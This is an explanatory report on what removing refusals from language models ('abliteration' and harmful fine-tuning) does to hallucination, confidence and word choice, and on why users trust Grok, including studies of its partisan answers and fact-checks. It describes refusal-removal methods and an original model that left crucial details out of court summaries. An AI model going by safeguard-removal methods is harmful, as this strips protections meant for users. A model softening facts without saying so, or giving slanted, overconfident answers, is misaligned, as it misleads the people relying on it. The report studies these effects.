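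Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, identified two patterns of internal activity in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. One accompanies refusals of harmful requests, and the other accompanies declining for lack of knowledge. They found the second by replacing the real names in ordinary factual questions with invented ones. Weakening the pattern for harmful requests also changed how often the model declined questions about things that don't exist.

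In one example, the question was who plays Susie Trenton, a made-up character, in the film *When We First Met*. The unaltered model reasoned that it didn't recall any such character and gave no name. With the harm pattern weakened, the model answered that Emily Lacey, who is also made up, played her.

This is a single example, and Itai and colleagues counted only how often the model declined, not how often its answers were correct. The two patterns also overlapped only slightly, with a similarity of 0.19 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, tested models from three families and likewise concluded that declining for safety and declining for lack of knowledge are distinct but related. Removing refusals therefore probably makes a model admit ignorance less often, though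 nobody has measured the size of this effect in the uncensored models that people download.

### What TruthfulQA and TofuEval measure

Researchers who test refusal-removed models for hallucination often use TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common false beliefs, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) ran it as a multiple-choice test and averaged two scores, one from questions with a single correct option and the other from questions with several. He subtracted this average from 100% to get what he called the hallucination rate, so a model that averages 45% has a rate of 55%.

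"Hallucination" is a loose term for what this test measures, because the word usually refers to things a model makes up, and a model that picks a popular myth from a list is repeating other people's mistake. Because the model only chooses from a list, the test also can't show whether it would invent a source, add a false detail to a true statement, or decline to answer. The questions deliberately target false beliefs, so a model that gets half of them wrong may still be right about most of what people ask it. The test has also been public since 2021, and some models may have seen the questions and answers during training.

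Another weakness is that when a question invites people to believe a myth, the true option will often be the more cautious one, such as "nothing in particular happens." If so, a model that had become less cautious would score worse even if it hadn't forgotten any facts.

TofuEval tests whether a model's summary agrees with the text it summarises. Halloran used transcripts of 50 city council meetings, with three topics for each, and had every model write three summaries per topic, for a total of 450 per model. GPT-4o then judged whether each summary was consistent with the transcript, and the hallucination rate is the share it judged inconsistent.

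A model could do well on TofuEval with very little factual knowledge, because everything it needs is in the transcript. A summary passes if it accurately reports a councillor's false statement. Longer summaries have more chances to contain an error, so wordy models may score worse. Even if all 450 summaries were independent, a rate near 35% could easily be off by about four points in either direction by chance. The margin is probably wider, because summaries of the same meeting aren't independent.

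Both tests have a more serious limitation. Models rarely refuse to discuss popular myths or council meetings, so the tests measure side effects on questions the original model would have answered anyway. They cannot measure how often an uncensored model is right about questions it used to decline, which is the figure missing from the example.

### Test scores before and after

Halloran compared six open-weight models, three of which write out their reasoning before answering, with altered copies. He made one set of copies by directly editing the models and another by harmful fine-tuning, which is further training that includes harmful examples. The table gives averages for the six models, and its last column covers seven tests of school science, common sense, exam knowledge and following instructions.

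| | Hallucination on TruthfulQA | Hallucination on TofuEval | Loss of general performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 52.8% | 34.4% | – |
| Directly edited | 56.4% | 32.7% | 2.2% |
| Harmfully fine-tuned | 61.7% | 75.6% | 13.4% |

Halloran's harmful fine-tuning raised the hallucination rate by 8.9 points on TruthfulQA and 41.2 points on TofuEval. These figures are weak evidence against the uncensored models that hobbyists make, because the training methods have little in common. Almost all of Halloran's training text came from ordinary books, whereas Hartford and others like him train their models on instructions paired with helpful replies, after taking out the refusals. A model trained to continue books will get worse at summarising a meeting on request. The instruction-following score of one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 79.9% to 30.9% after the training, and 96.7%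 of its summaries then contained an inconsistency.

Some of the increase may come from fine-tuning itself, whether or not the examples are harmful. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a standard training method that rewards the replies judges prefer raised three models' hallucination rates from 18.2% to 23.8%, from 7.2% to 9.2% and from 9.8% to 14.2%. The paper attributes this to the method rewarding fluent, confident replies whether or not they are correct. Mainstream companies also train their chatbots on people's preferences, so critics could fairly say that ordinary commercial training can make a model less accurate, but removing the model's refusals afterwards doesn't undo that training.

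Fine-tuning doesn't always cause this damage. Halloran trained the edited models further on 243,000 ordinary instructions and found no significant increase in hallucination. The effect evidently depends on the training material, so a result for one fine-tuned model doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

Direct editing, which hobbyists call "abliteration", is more relevant to what people download. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, calls it the standard method behind popular uncensored open-weight models. In Halloran's tests, all six edited models scored lower on TruthfulQA, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The three reasoning models lost an average of 4.8 points, and the other three lost an average of 2.4.

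On TofuEval, the edited models' hallucination rate fell by an average of 1.7 points, almost entirely because Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 54.7% to 43.3%. The other five models' rates rose by an average of 0.3 points, which is well within what chance could produce. Halloran's results therefore suggest that direct editing makes models slightly more likely to choose a popular falsehood and has no consistent effect on how faithfully they summarise.

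A larger model lost more on TruthfulQA. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing refusals from Llama 3.3 70B by direct editing lowered its TruthfulQA score from 71.5 to 64.4. The model's scores for exam knowledge, common sense and following instructions each changed by less than one point.

If the edited model still scores about as well on exams, it probably hasn't lost much knowledge. It may have become more likely to repeat what people commonly say, which would make it less truthful, or it may just be less likely to pick cautious-sounding options, which would mainly be a change of style. A multiple-choice test can't distinguish between the two. Neither supports the argument that filters were holding back more accurate answers, because removing them should then have raised the scores.

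Some sellers promise better answers. Alby, which sells access to uncensored models, tells customers that a heavily filtered model spends part of its effort "deciding whether it's allowed to answer", and that removing this burden lets the whole model work on the question. If that were right, edited models should do better on ordinary tasks. None of Halloran's six improved on average, and their losses ranged from nothing to 5.5%. The theory is also doubtful because most models do roughly the same amount of computation for each word, whatever the subject. A reasoning model could waste some of its written reasoning on whether it is allowed to answer, but the two largest losses were in reasoning models.

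Suppose that editing lowered the accuracy of the model in the opening example by 3.6 points, the average loss on TruthfulQA, on the 80 questions it already answered. It would then give about 81 true answers and 19 false ones in total, instead of 84 and 16. Most of the additional falsehoods would still come from the 20 questions it used to decline. TruthfulQA is too unusual a test for this to be a forecast, but the calculation suggests that errors on previously declined questions, which have not been measured, could easily outnumber the errors that editing adds elsewhere.

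### Where removing refusals helped

The Swiss study comes closest to testing models on material they would otherwise refuse. Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use AI models to translate and summarise rulings, some of which describe violent and sexual crimes in detail. Wuhrmann and colleagues built 5,200 requests from 100 of the most severe passages in public rulings. The original Llama model refused 6.8% of the requests and attached warnings to 7.9% of its replies. The edited model refused none and attached warnings to 5.1%.

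The original model also deliberately left out or toned down explicit details in 12.3% of its summaries, according to an AI judge, compared with 3.7% for the edited model. The researchers don't treat this as a main result because their AI judges often disagreed about what counted as softening, and the two models' summaries differed in length. But when they read some of the summaries themselves, they found that the original model sometimes omitted crucial details of an offence that the edited one kept. A magistrate who read only the softened summary could misjudge how serious the crime was, because the text wouldn't show that details were missing.

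Removing the refusals seems to have done little harm to the translations. Three AI judges rated the edited model's translations 0.01 to 0.09 points lower than the original's on a five-point scale. For a court clerk, then, the edited model was probably the more faithful one. But it only had to translate facts that were already in the document. When a chatbot answers a question from memory, it has no such document to keep it accurate, and the user has none to check the answer against.

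Removing refusals can also improve what models report about themselves. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity and tested whether the model could detect it. They measured how much more often a model reported a concept when one had been planted than when none had. Removing refusals widened this gap in all five models, by 14.6 to 58.2 points under the most favourable settings. The gains were often smaller with a weaker or stronger planted concept, and in one model they were negligible on average at one of the strengths tested.

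Refusal training may well teach a model to deny noticing anything about itself. If so, removing refusals lets the model report what it detects more accurately. This is the best evidence that refusals can suppress correct answers. But it concerns only the model's internal state, and being better at detecting a concept planted there doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate about other subjects, such as vaccines.

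### The missing test of popular models

Nobody seems to have published a test that asks a well-known uncensored model and the model it was made from the same ordinary factual questions, lets both answer in their own words, and counts the errors. This would be the most useful test, but it seems to be missing even for Dolphin, Hartford's series of uncensored models and one of the best known. Most of the evidence about accuracy therefore comes from copies that researchers made for their own experiments, and from tests in which the model chose answers from a list or worked from a supplied text.

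A good test would sort the questions into those the original model answers, those it declines as dangerous or controversial, and those it declines because it doesn't know the answer. An uncensored model might do well on the controversial questions and badly on the ones the original didn't know, which a single accuracy figure would not show. The testers would also have to decide how to score refusals, because counting them as errors would favour the uncensored model and ignoring them would favour the filtered one.

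Some enthusiasts distinguish a model's willingness to answer from its accuracy. In *Recommendation of AI services*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, one user said that another really wanted a lower refusal rate, and that nobody could say whether uncensoring a model would make it "tell the truth more". The published evidence largely supports this assessment.

### More optimism and fewer words of doubt

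Removing refusals can change a model's judgements on subjects that have nothing to do with refusing. Fafuła tested this on stock market predictions, using Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and a copy of each that had been directly edited to remove refusals. Each model was told to act as the research director of an investment fund. Every week for 18 weeks, all four read the same reports on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted whether each share would go up or down. Each model made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 calls.

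The original models never refused the task, so any difference between a model and its edited copy was a side effect of the editing. Because weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, a consistent difference is also more likely to reflect a model's tendencies than its knowledge.

Fafuła preregistered three predictions, putting them on record before collecting the main data. This matters because a researcher who looks at enough results afterwards will usually find something striking by chance.

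| Change after editing | Gemma | Qwen | Preregistered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that were "up" | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Yes, and confirmed |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own call | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Not as a prediction |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of that criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 | Yes, but he chose the word list too late |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 | No |
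| Skill at predicting prices | No gain | No gain | No |

The remaining prediction was that the original models would more often state a confidence of 0.45 or below. It failed because hardly any model stated a confidence that low. The extra optimism was therefore the only confirmed prediction, and Fafuła presents the other changes as exploratory.

A rising market can't explain the edited copies' optimism, because each model and its copy read identical reports. The copies were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell. But the rising market did make the edited Gemma model look more accurate. Shares in the largest Warsaw companies rose 15.4% over the period. In rising weeks, the edited model's calls on those companies earned an average of 0.57%, while the original's lost 0.04%. In falling weeks, the edited model's calls lost 0.61% and the original's gained 0.05%. Someone who tried both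 during a good month might have mistaken the uncensored model's greater tendency to predict gains for greater accuracy.

The change in wording is more directly relevant to over-trust. Both edited models used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertain" when criticising their own calls, although those calls were no better. They also wrote more, and an IT worker at the Swiss court who tried the edited Llama model also found it wordier. Since readers tend to believe longer and more confident answers, these changes could make an edited model more persuasive without making it more accurate.

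That does not yet show that it happens. The edited models also used more words such as "although" and "despite", which could make their criticism sound more balanced. In Gemma, these words more than offset the missing uncertainty words, and its average stated confidence fell very slightly. If removing refusals made models bolder, as is popularly believed, confidence should have risen in both models. Fafuła concludes that the effect on confidence depends on the original model and that nobody can predict it without testing. He tested only one task, in Polish, on two models edited by the same person, so the results might not apply to medical advice in English.

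He also found that the copies people download can differ from the originals for reasons unrelated to refusals. The edited Gemma model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so he discarded those results and reran the model with the correct file. An earlier pilot had compared two models compressed with different software, and its main finding, that editing removes a model's expressions of doubt, did not fully hold up in the better-controlled test. Most home users wouldn't notice such faults, and might attribute a strange answer to the missing refusals or mistake it for candour.

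### Words that uncensored models still avoid

Removing refusals doesn't necessarily restore everything that filtering took away. The developers at the website Morgin.ai noticed this while trying to make money on Polymarket, a betting site where people can wager on which words a politician will use. They trained a supposedly uncensored model to imitate Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary. According to llmmadness's *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, the project failed, and the developers then investigated how models handle politically or socially charged words.

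A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. After "The family faces immediate", one model might strongly favour "deportation" and another "financial", as in "financial hardship". Morgin.ai compared seven models from five developers, none yet trained to refuse requests. Models whose developers had filtered the training text for safety gave charged words a fraction of the probability that models trained on openly available text gave them. Morgin.ai calls this gap "the flinch".

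If a model prefers milder words than a person would use because of its training text, removing refusals later won't change that, for the same reason that it can't add hacking knowledge the model never learned. An uncensored copy might then answer every question and still use milder words, leaving its users with some of the soft censorship they had hoped to escape.

It is less clear how much of the gap is due to safety filtering. Developers train their models on different text, and a model trained on more business news and fewer political speeches would give "financial" a higher probability even if nobody intended it. A fair comparison would measure how much the models differ on neutral words, such as the names of foods. It is also hard to say what probability a charged word should have, because "financial" is a good continuation of the sentence too.

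A milder word can also be more accurate. "Deportation" is more informative than "removal" if a family is being expelled from the country, but it is wrong if the family is only moving house. Morgin.ai's test measured which words the models were more likely to use, not whether the resulting sentences were true.

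## Whether Grok's users trust its candour or its politics

Grok is the best-documented permissive chatbot, because people question it publicly on Elon Musk's social network, X, often by replying to a post with "@grok is this true?" It is hard to tell from these exchanges whether people believe a chatbot more when they think it hides nothing, because Musk has promoted Grok both as truth-seeking and as an alternative to "woke" rivals. A conservative may believe its answers because he thinks it is candid, because he thinks it shares his politics, or because he trusts AI in general.

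Researchers could partly separate these explanations by showing people the same answer with and without Grok's name. If people trust Grok for its candour, the name should make the answer more convincing to people of any party. If they trust it for its politics, the name should make the answer more convincing to Republicans and less convincing to Democrats. If they trust AI in general, the name should hardly matter. The first two predictions overlap, however, because Republicans are probably readier to believe that other companies' filters hide the truth.

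Popularity is a poor substitute for such a test, because people on X have Grok at hand whether they trust it or not. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 8% of US adults use Grok, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 6% for Claude. In Britain, YouGov's *Have Grok's controversies left it trailing behind other AI brands* gives Grok a score of −22.4 for general impression, against an average of −1.2, and Britons also think it less accurate than its rivals. If people over-trust Grok, they are more likely to be a minority who already like it than the public at large.

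### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed the English-language fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity's chatbot between February and September 2025. The latest version of the paper covers 1,555,275 requests, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). A version from February 2026 covered 1,671,841.

People who asked Grok leaned Republican, and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. In posts about the earlier version, Rand wrote that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. If X merely had more Republican users, both chatbots should have attracted more Republicans, so users must partly have been choosing between the two. Democrats' dislike of Musk could explain that choice as much as Republicans' liking for Grok.

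Grok often disagreed with Republicans who wanted it to take their side. Users of both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. People who see Grok contradict their own side have a fairly good reason to trust it more, since flattery can't explain the answer. This is the best evidence for a candour effect among Grok's users, but nobody has shown that those Republicans believed the verdicts or went back to Grok for others. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found that 76.8% of the users in their data had called on Grok only once, but they sampled 169,137 exchanges from a much larger number, so many of those users had probably called on it at other times.

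A request for a fact-check is also weak evidence of trust. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true", and an AI model classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. A user who tags Grok to embarrass an opponent wants its support and may not care whether the answer is right.

### How accurate Grok is

For the latest version of their paper, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. When two fact-checkers disagree about a post, no verdict can match both, so Grok-3 was not necessarily wrong about the other 42.1%. That makes 59.3% a more realistic standard than 100%, and with only 188 posts, the 1.4-point gap could easily be chance.

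The February version used 100 posts and was less favourable to Grok. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. But Grok-4 agreed with the fact-checkers 64% of the time when the researchers used it through its API instead of on X.

That version also compared the two chatbots on posts that both had rated. They agreed on 52.6% of these posts. On 13.6%, one called a claim true and the other called it false, so the answer a user read depended on which chatbot they asked.

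In Wack and Warren's data, Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the posts for which they had its reply, and gave a mixed verdict on another 20.0%. But only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, so users who wanted to check the others would have had to find sources themselves. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

More recent tests put Grok well behind the best chatbots on some questions. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models on practical questions about voting in the United States and counted the answers that were accurate, specific and complete. GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. Grok 4.3 scored 66%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6 (64%), DeepSeek V4 Pro (63%) and Meta's Muse Spark (61%). A true answer still failed if it left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline, so the 34% of answers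 that Grok failed were not all false.

Breaking news may be harder for Grok to assess. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that Grok mistook an AI-generated picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances for a real scene from an arson attack in London. Gemini also made errors in the same exercise. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that Grok is more accurate when it can find relevant work by professional fact-checkers, which it often can't do in the first hours of a story.

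On this evidence, it would be reasonable to trust Grok 4.3 about voting rules roughly as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and less than GPT-5.5. Anyone who trusted it more than GPT-5.5 because it seemed franker would be over-trusting it.

### Grok's measured politics

Grok's answers are less conservative than its reputation suggests. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Arya is the chatbot of Gab, a right-wing social network.

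| Chatbot | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | One answer | The rest |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. It argued for only one side in 73% of its answers, so people who like a chatbot to take a position would find it more satisfying than Gemini. They would find GPT-5.5 at least as satisfying, though it isn't marketed as uncensored. On transgender rights, Grok gave only the right-leaning view, which matches Musk's own. The Decoder takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention, which is plausible but hard to establish from one topic. It also cautions that some right-leaning positions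 in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so leaning left does not always make an answer less accurate.

In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok chose the Republican even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

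These recommendations seem to depend heavily on what Grok finds online. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a Christian conservative voter guide was among Grok's search results for 39% of the answers, and that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access. The researchers also found extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of Grok's requests. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Post had tested an earlier version of Grok, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but users may well find Grok conservative when they ask how to vote and left-leaning when they ask about taxes.

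Ordinary people have also judged chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes 180,126 such judgements by 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by one of the researchers, reports that people judged Grok's answers the most left-wing among the major models available by late summer 2025.

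Republicans on X were turning to Grok for fact-checks during the same period. Its reputation, or Musk's, is a more likely reason than the slant of its answers, which did not sound conservative to people who didn't know which model wrote them. However, the version that replies on X may have sounded different from the one in the study.

PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes a test in which Grok and its main rivals responded to ten polarising statements. None of the models declined, and Grok's positions were close to those of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Users who asked about those subjects would have found Grok no more candid than its rivals.

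### What happens when people see the name

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, which comes closer than any other study to testing a label effect for a permissive chatbot. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew the fact-check came from Grok, their responses divided along party lines. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Rand adds that trust in Grok was "highly polarized".

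This result would be expected if people treat the name "Grok" mainly as a political signal. If both parties had accepted Grok's reputation for candour, the verdicts would have been more convincing to everyone. Perceived candour could still explain part of the effect among Republicans, if they believe Musk's claims about truth-seeking and Democrats don't.

The parties can respond differently to Grok without anyone trusting it too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unnamed fact-check moves members of both parties by 10 points. Naming Grok might raise the figure to 14 for Republicans and leave it at 10 for Democrats, or leave it at 10 for Republicans and lower it to 6 for Democrats. The parties end up 4 points apart either way, but the name increases trust only in the first case. In the second, Democrats are discounting an answer they would otherwise have accepted, which is under-reliance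 if the answer is right.

### Chatbots with a visible political side

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested the effect of political agreement without Grok's other associations. They built two chatbots from GPT-5.1, one that searched left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC and one that searched right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each had instructions to reflect its side's principles, but also to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. Participants saw a list of example outlets, and most worked out which way each chatbot leaned.

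The 705 participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and then rated their trust again. In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots, and in the second, 293 people chose one. The table gives the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | Both chatbots | Chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot said so | +0.93 | +1.09 |
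| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the chatbot said so | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict raised it. People were less swayed when the chatbot called a false headline true, but their trust in the headline still rose. They over-relied on the chatbots even though nobody had described them as candid. The size of the effect is uncertain because the chatbots' mistakes were not randomly assigned and may have involved headlines that were harder to judge. The study also had no comparison group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot.

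Political agreement mattered much less. It made no measurable difference to how far a chatbot reduced trust in false headlines. For true headlines in the first study, the effect depended on how far the headline itself was from the participant's politics. He and colleagues measured both distances in steps on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, and their regression gives

effect of one more step between user and chatbot = 0.099 − 0.051 × (steps between user and headline)

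For a headline four steps from the participant's own views, each further step between participant and chatbot reduced the rise in trust by about 0.1 points. A chatbot three steps further away would therefore raise trust by about 0.3 points less, which is a third of the average rise. For headlines close to the participant's own views, the chatbot's politics made no significant difference. The most effective chatbots for distant headlines were the ones participants saw as fairly moderate, so participants were not simply believing their own side.

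Politics had a stronger effect on which chatbot people chose. In the second study, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate, correctly labelling 80% to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the other. So people who chose a chatbot for its politics could get more wrong answers, even if they trusted each answer no more than other users did. Grok's reputation might attract users in the same way.

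### Republicans and AI in general

Republicans may also trust Grok partly because it is an AI. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) tested this possibility without naming a chatbot. She showed 1,450 Republicans invented social media posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Some posts carried a fact-checking label from an AI, other users or independent fact-checkers. She recorded whether participants reacted to, shared or commented on each post.

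Participants engaged with 57.5% of the unlabelled posts, and a label lowered that by an average of 1.8 percentage points. The AI label reduced engagement with false posts most reliably, while the independent fact-checkers' label had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than people. The AI label did not mention Grok or censorship, so neither can explain the result. But the effect was small, and she measured engagement rather than belief. Someone might still believe a post but not share it because the label made it embarrassing.

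People seem to treat corrections from a machine differently. In a small study of 100 corrections on X, Caramancion (2026) found that personal attacks followed 72% of the corrections written by people and none of Grok's. The people Grok corrected may have thought it was impartial, or they may just have seen no point in insulting software.

Republicans now trust most AI companies more than Democrats do, and the partisan gap in OpenAI's reputation score grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 points in 2026, according to Axios (2026). If a survey found that Republicans trust Grok more than Democrats do, researchers would therefore need to compare that gap with the one for ChatGPT. For example, if the gap were 12 points for ChatGPT and a hypothetical 30 for Grok, only 18 points would need an explanation specific to Grok.

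### Separating candour from politics

General trust in AI can explain why fact-checks from an unnamed AI changed people's beliefs, why chatbots of either political leaning changed how much people trusted headlines, and why Republicans responded to a plain AI label. It can't explain why Republicans preferred Grok to Perplexity, or why naming Grok divided the parties when naming Perplexity did not, but political reputation explains both. Candour may also increase trust, particularly among Republicans who trusted Grok more because they saw it contradict their own side, but general trust in AI and political reputation are enough to explain the other findings.

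Some users may not distinguish Grok's candour from its politics. A conservative who thinks that other chatbots suppress his side's facts will expect an uncensored one to be both franker and more conservative, and he may not be able to say which of these he trusts. Researchers could separate them by keeping a chatbot's answers the same while varying whether it is described as uncensored or filtered and whether the company behind it is described as conservative or liberal. If calling the chatbot uncensored led Republicans to accept more of its wrong answers whichever company was named, perceived candour would affect trust independently of politics. If it did so only when the company was conservative, they would probably be taking the word as a sign of the chatbot's politics.
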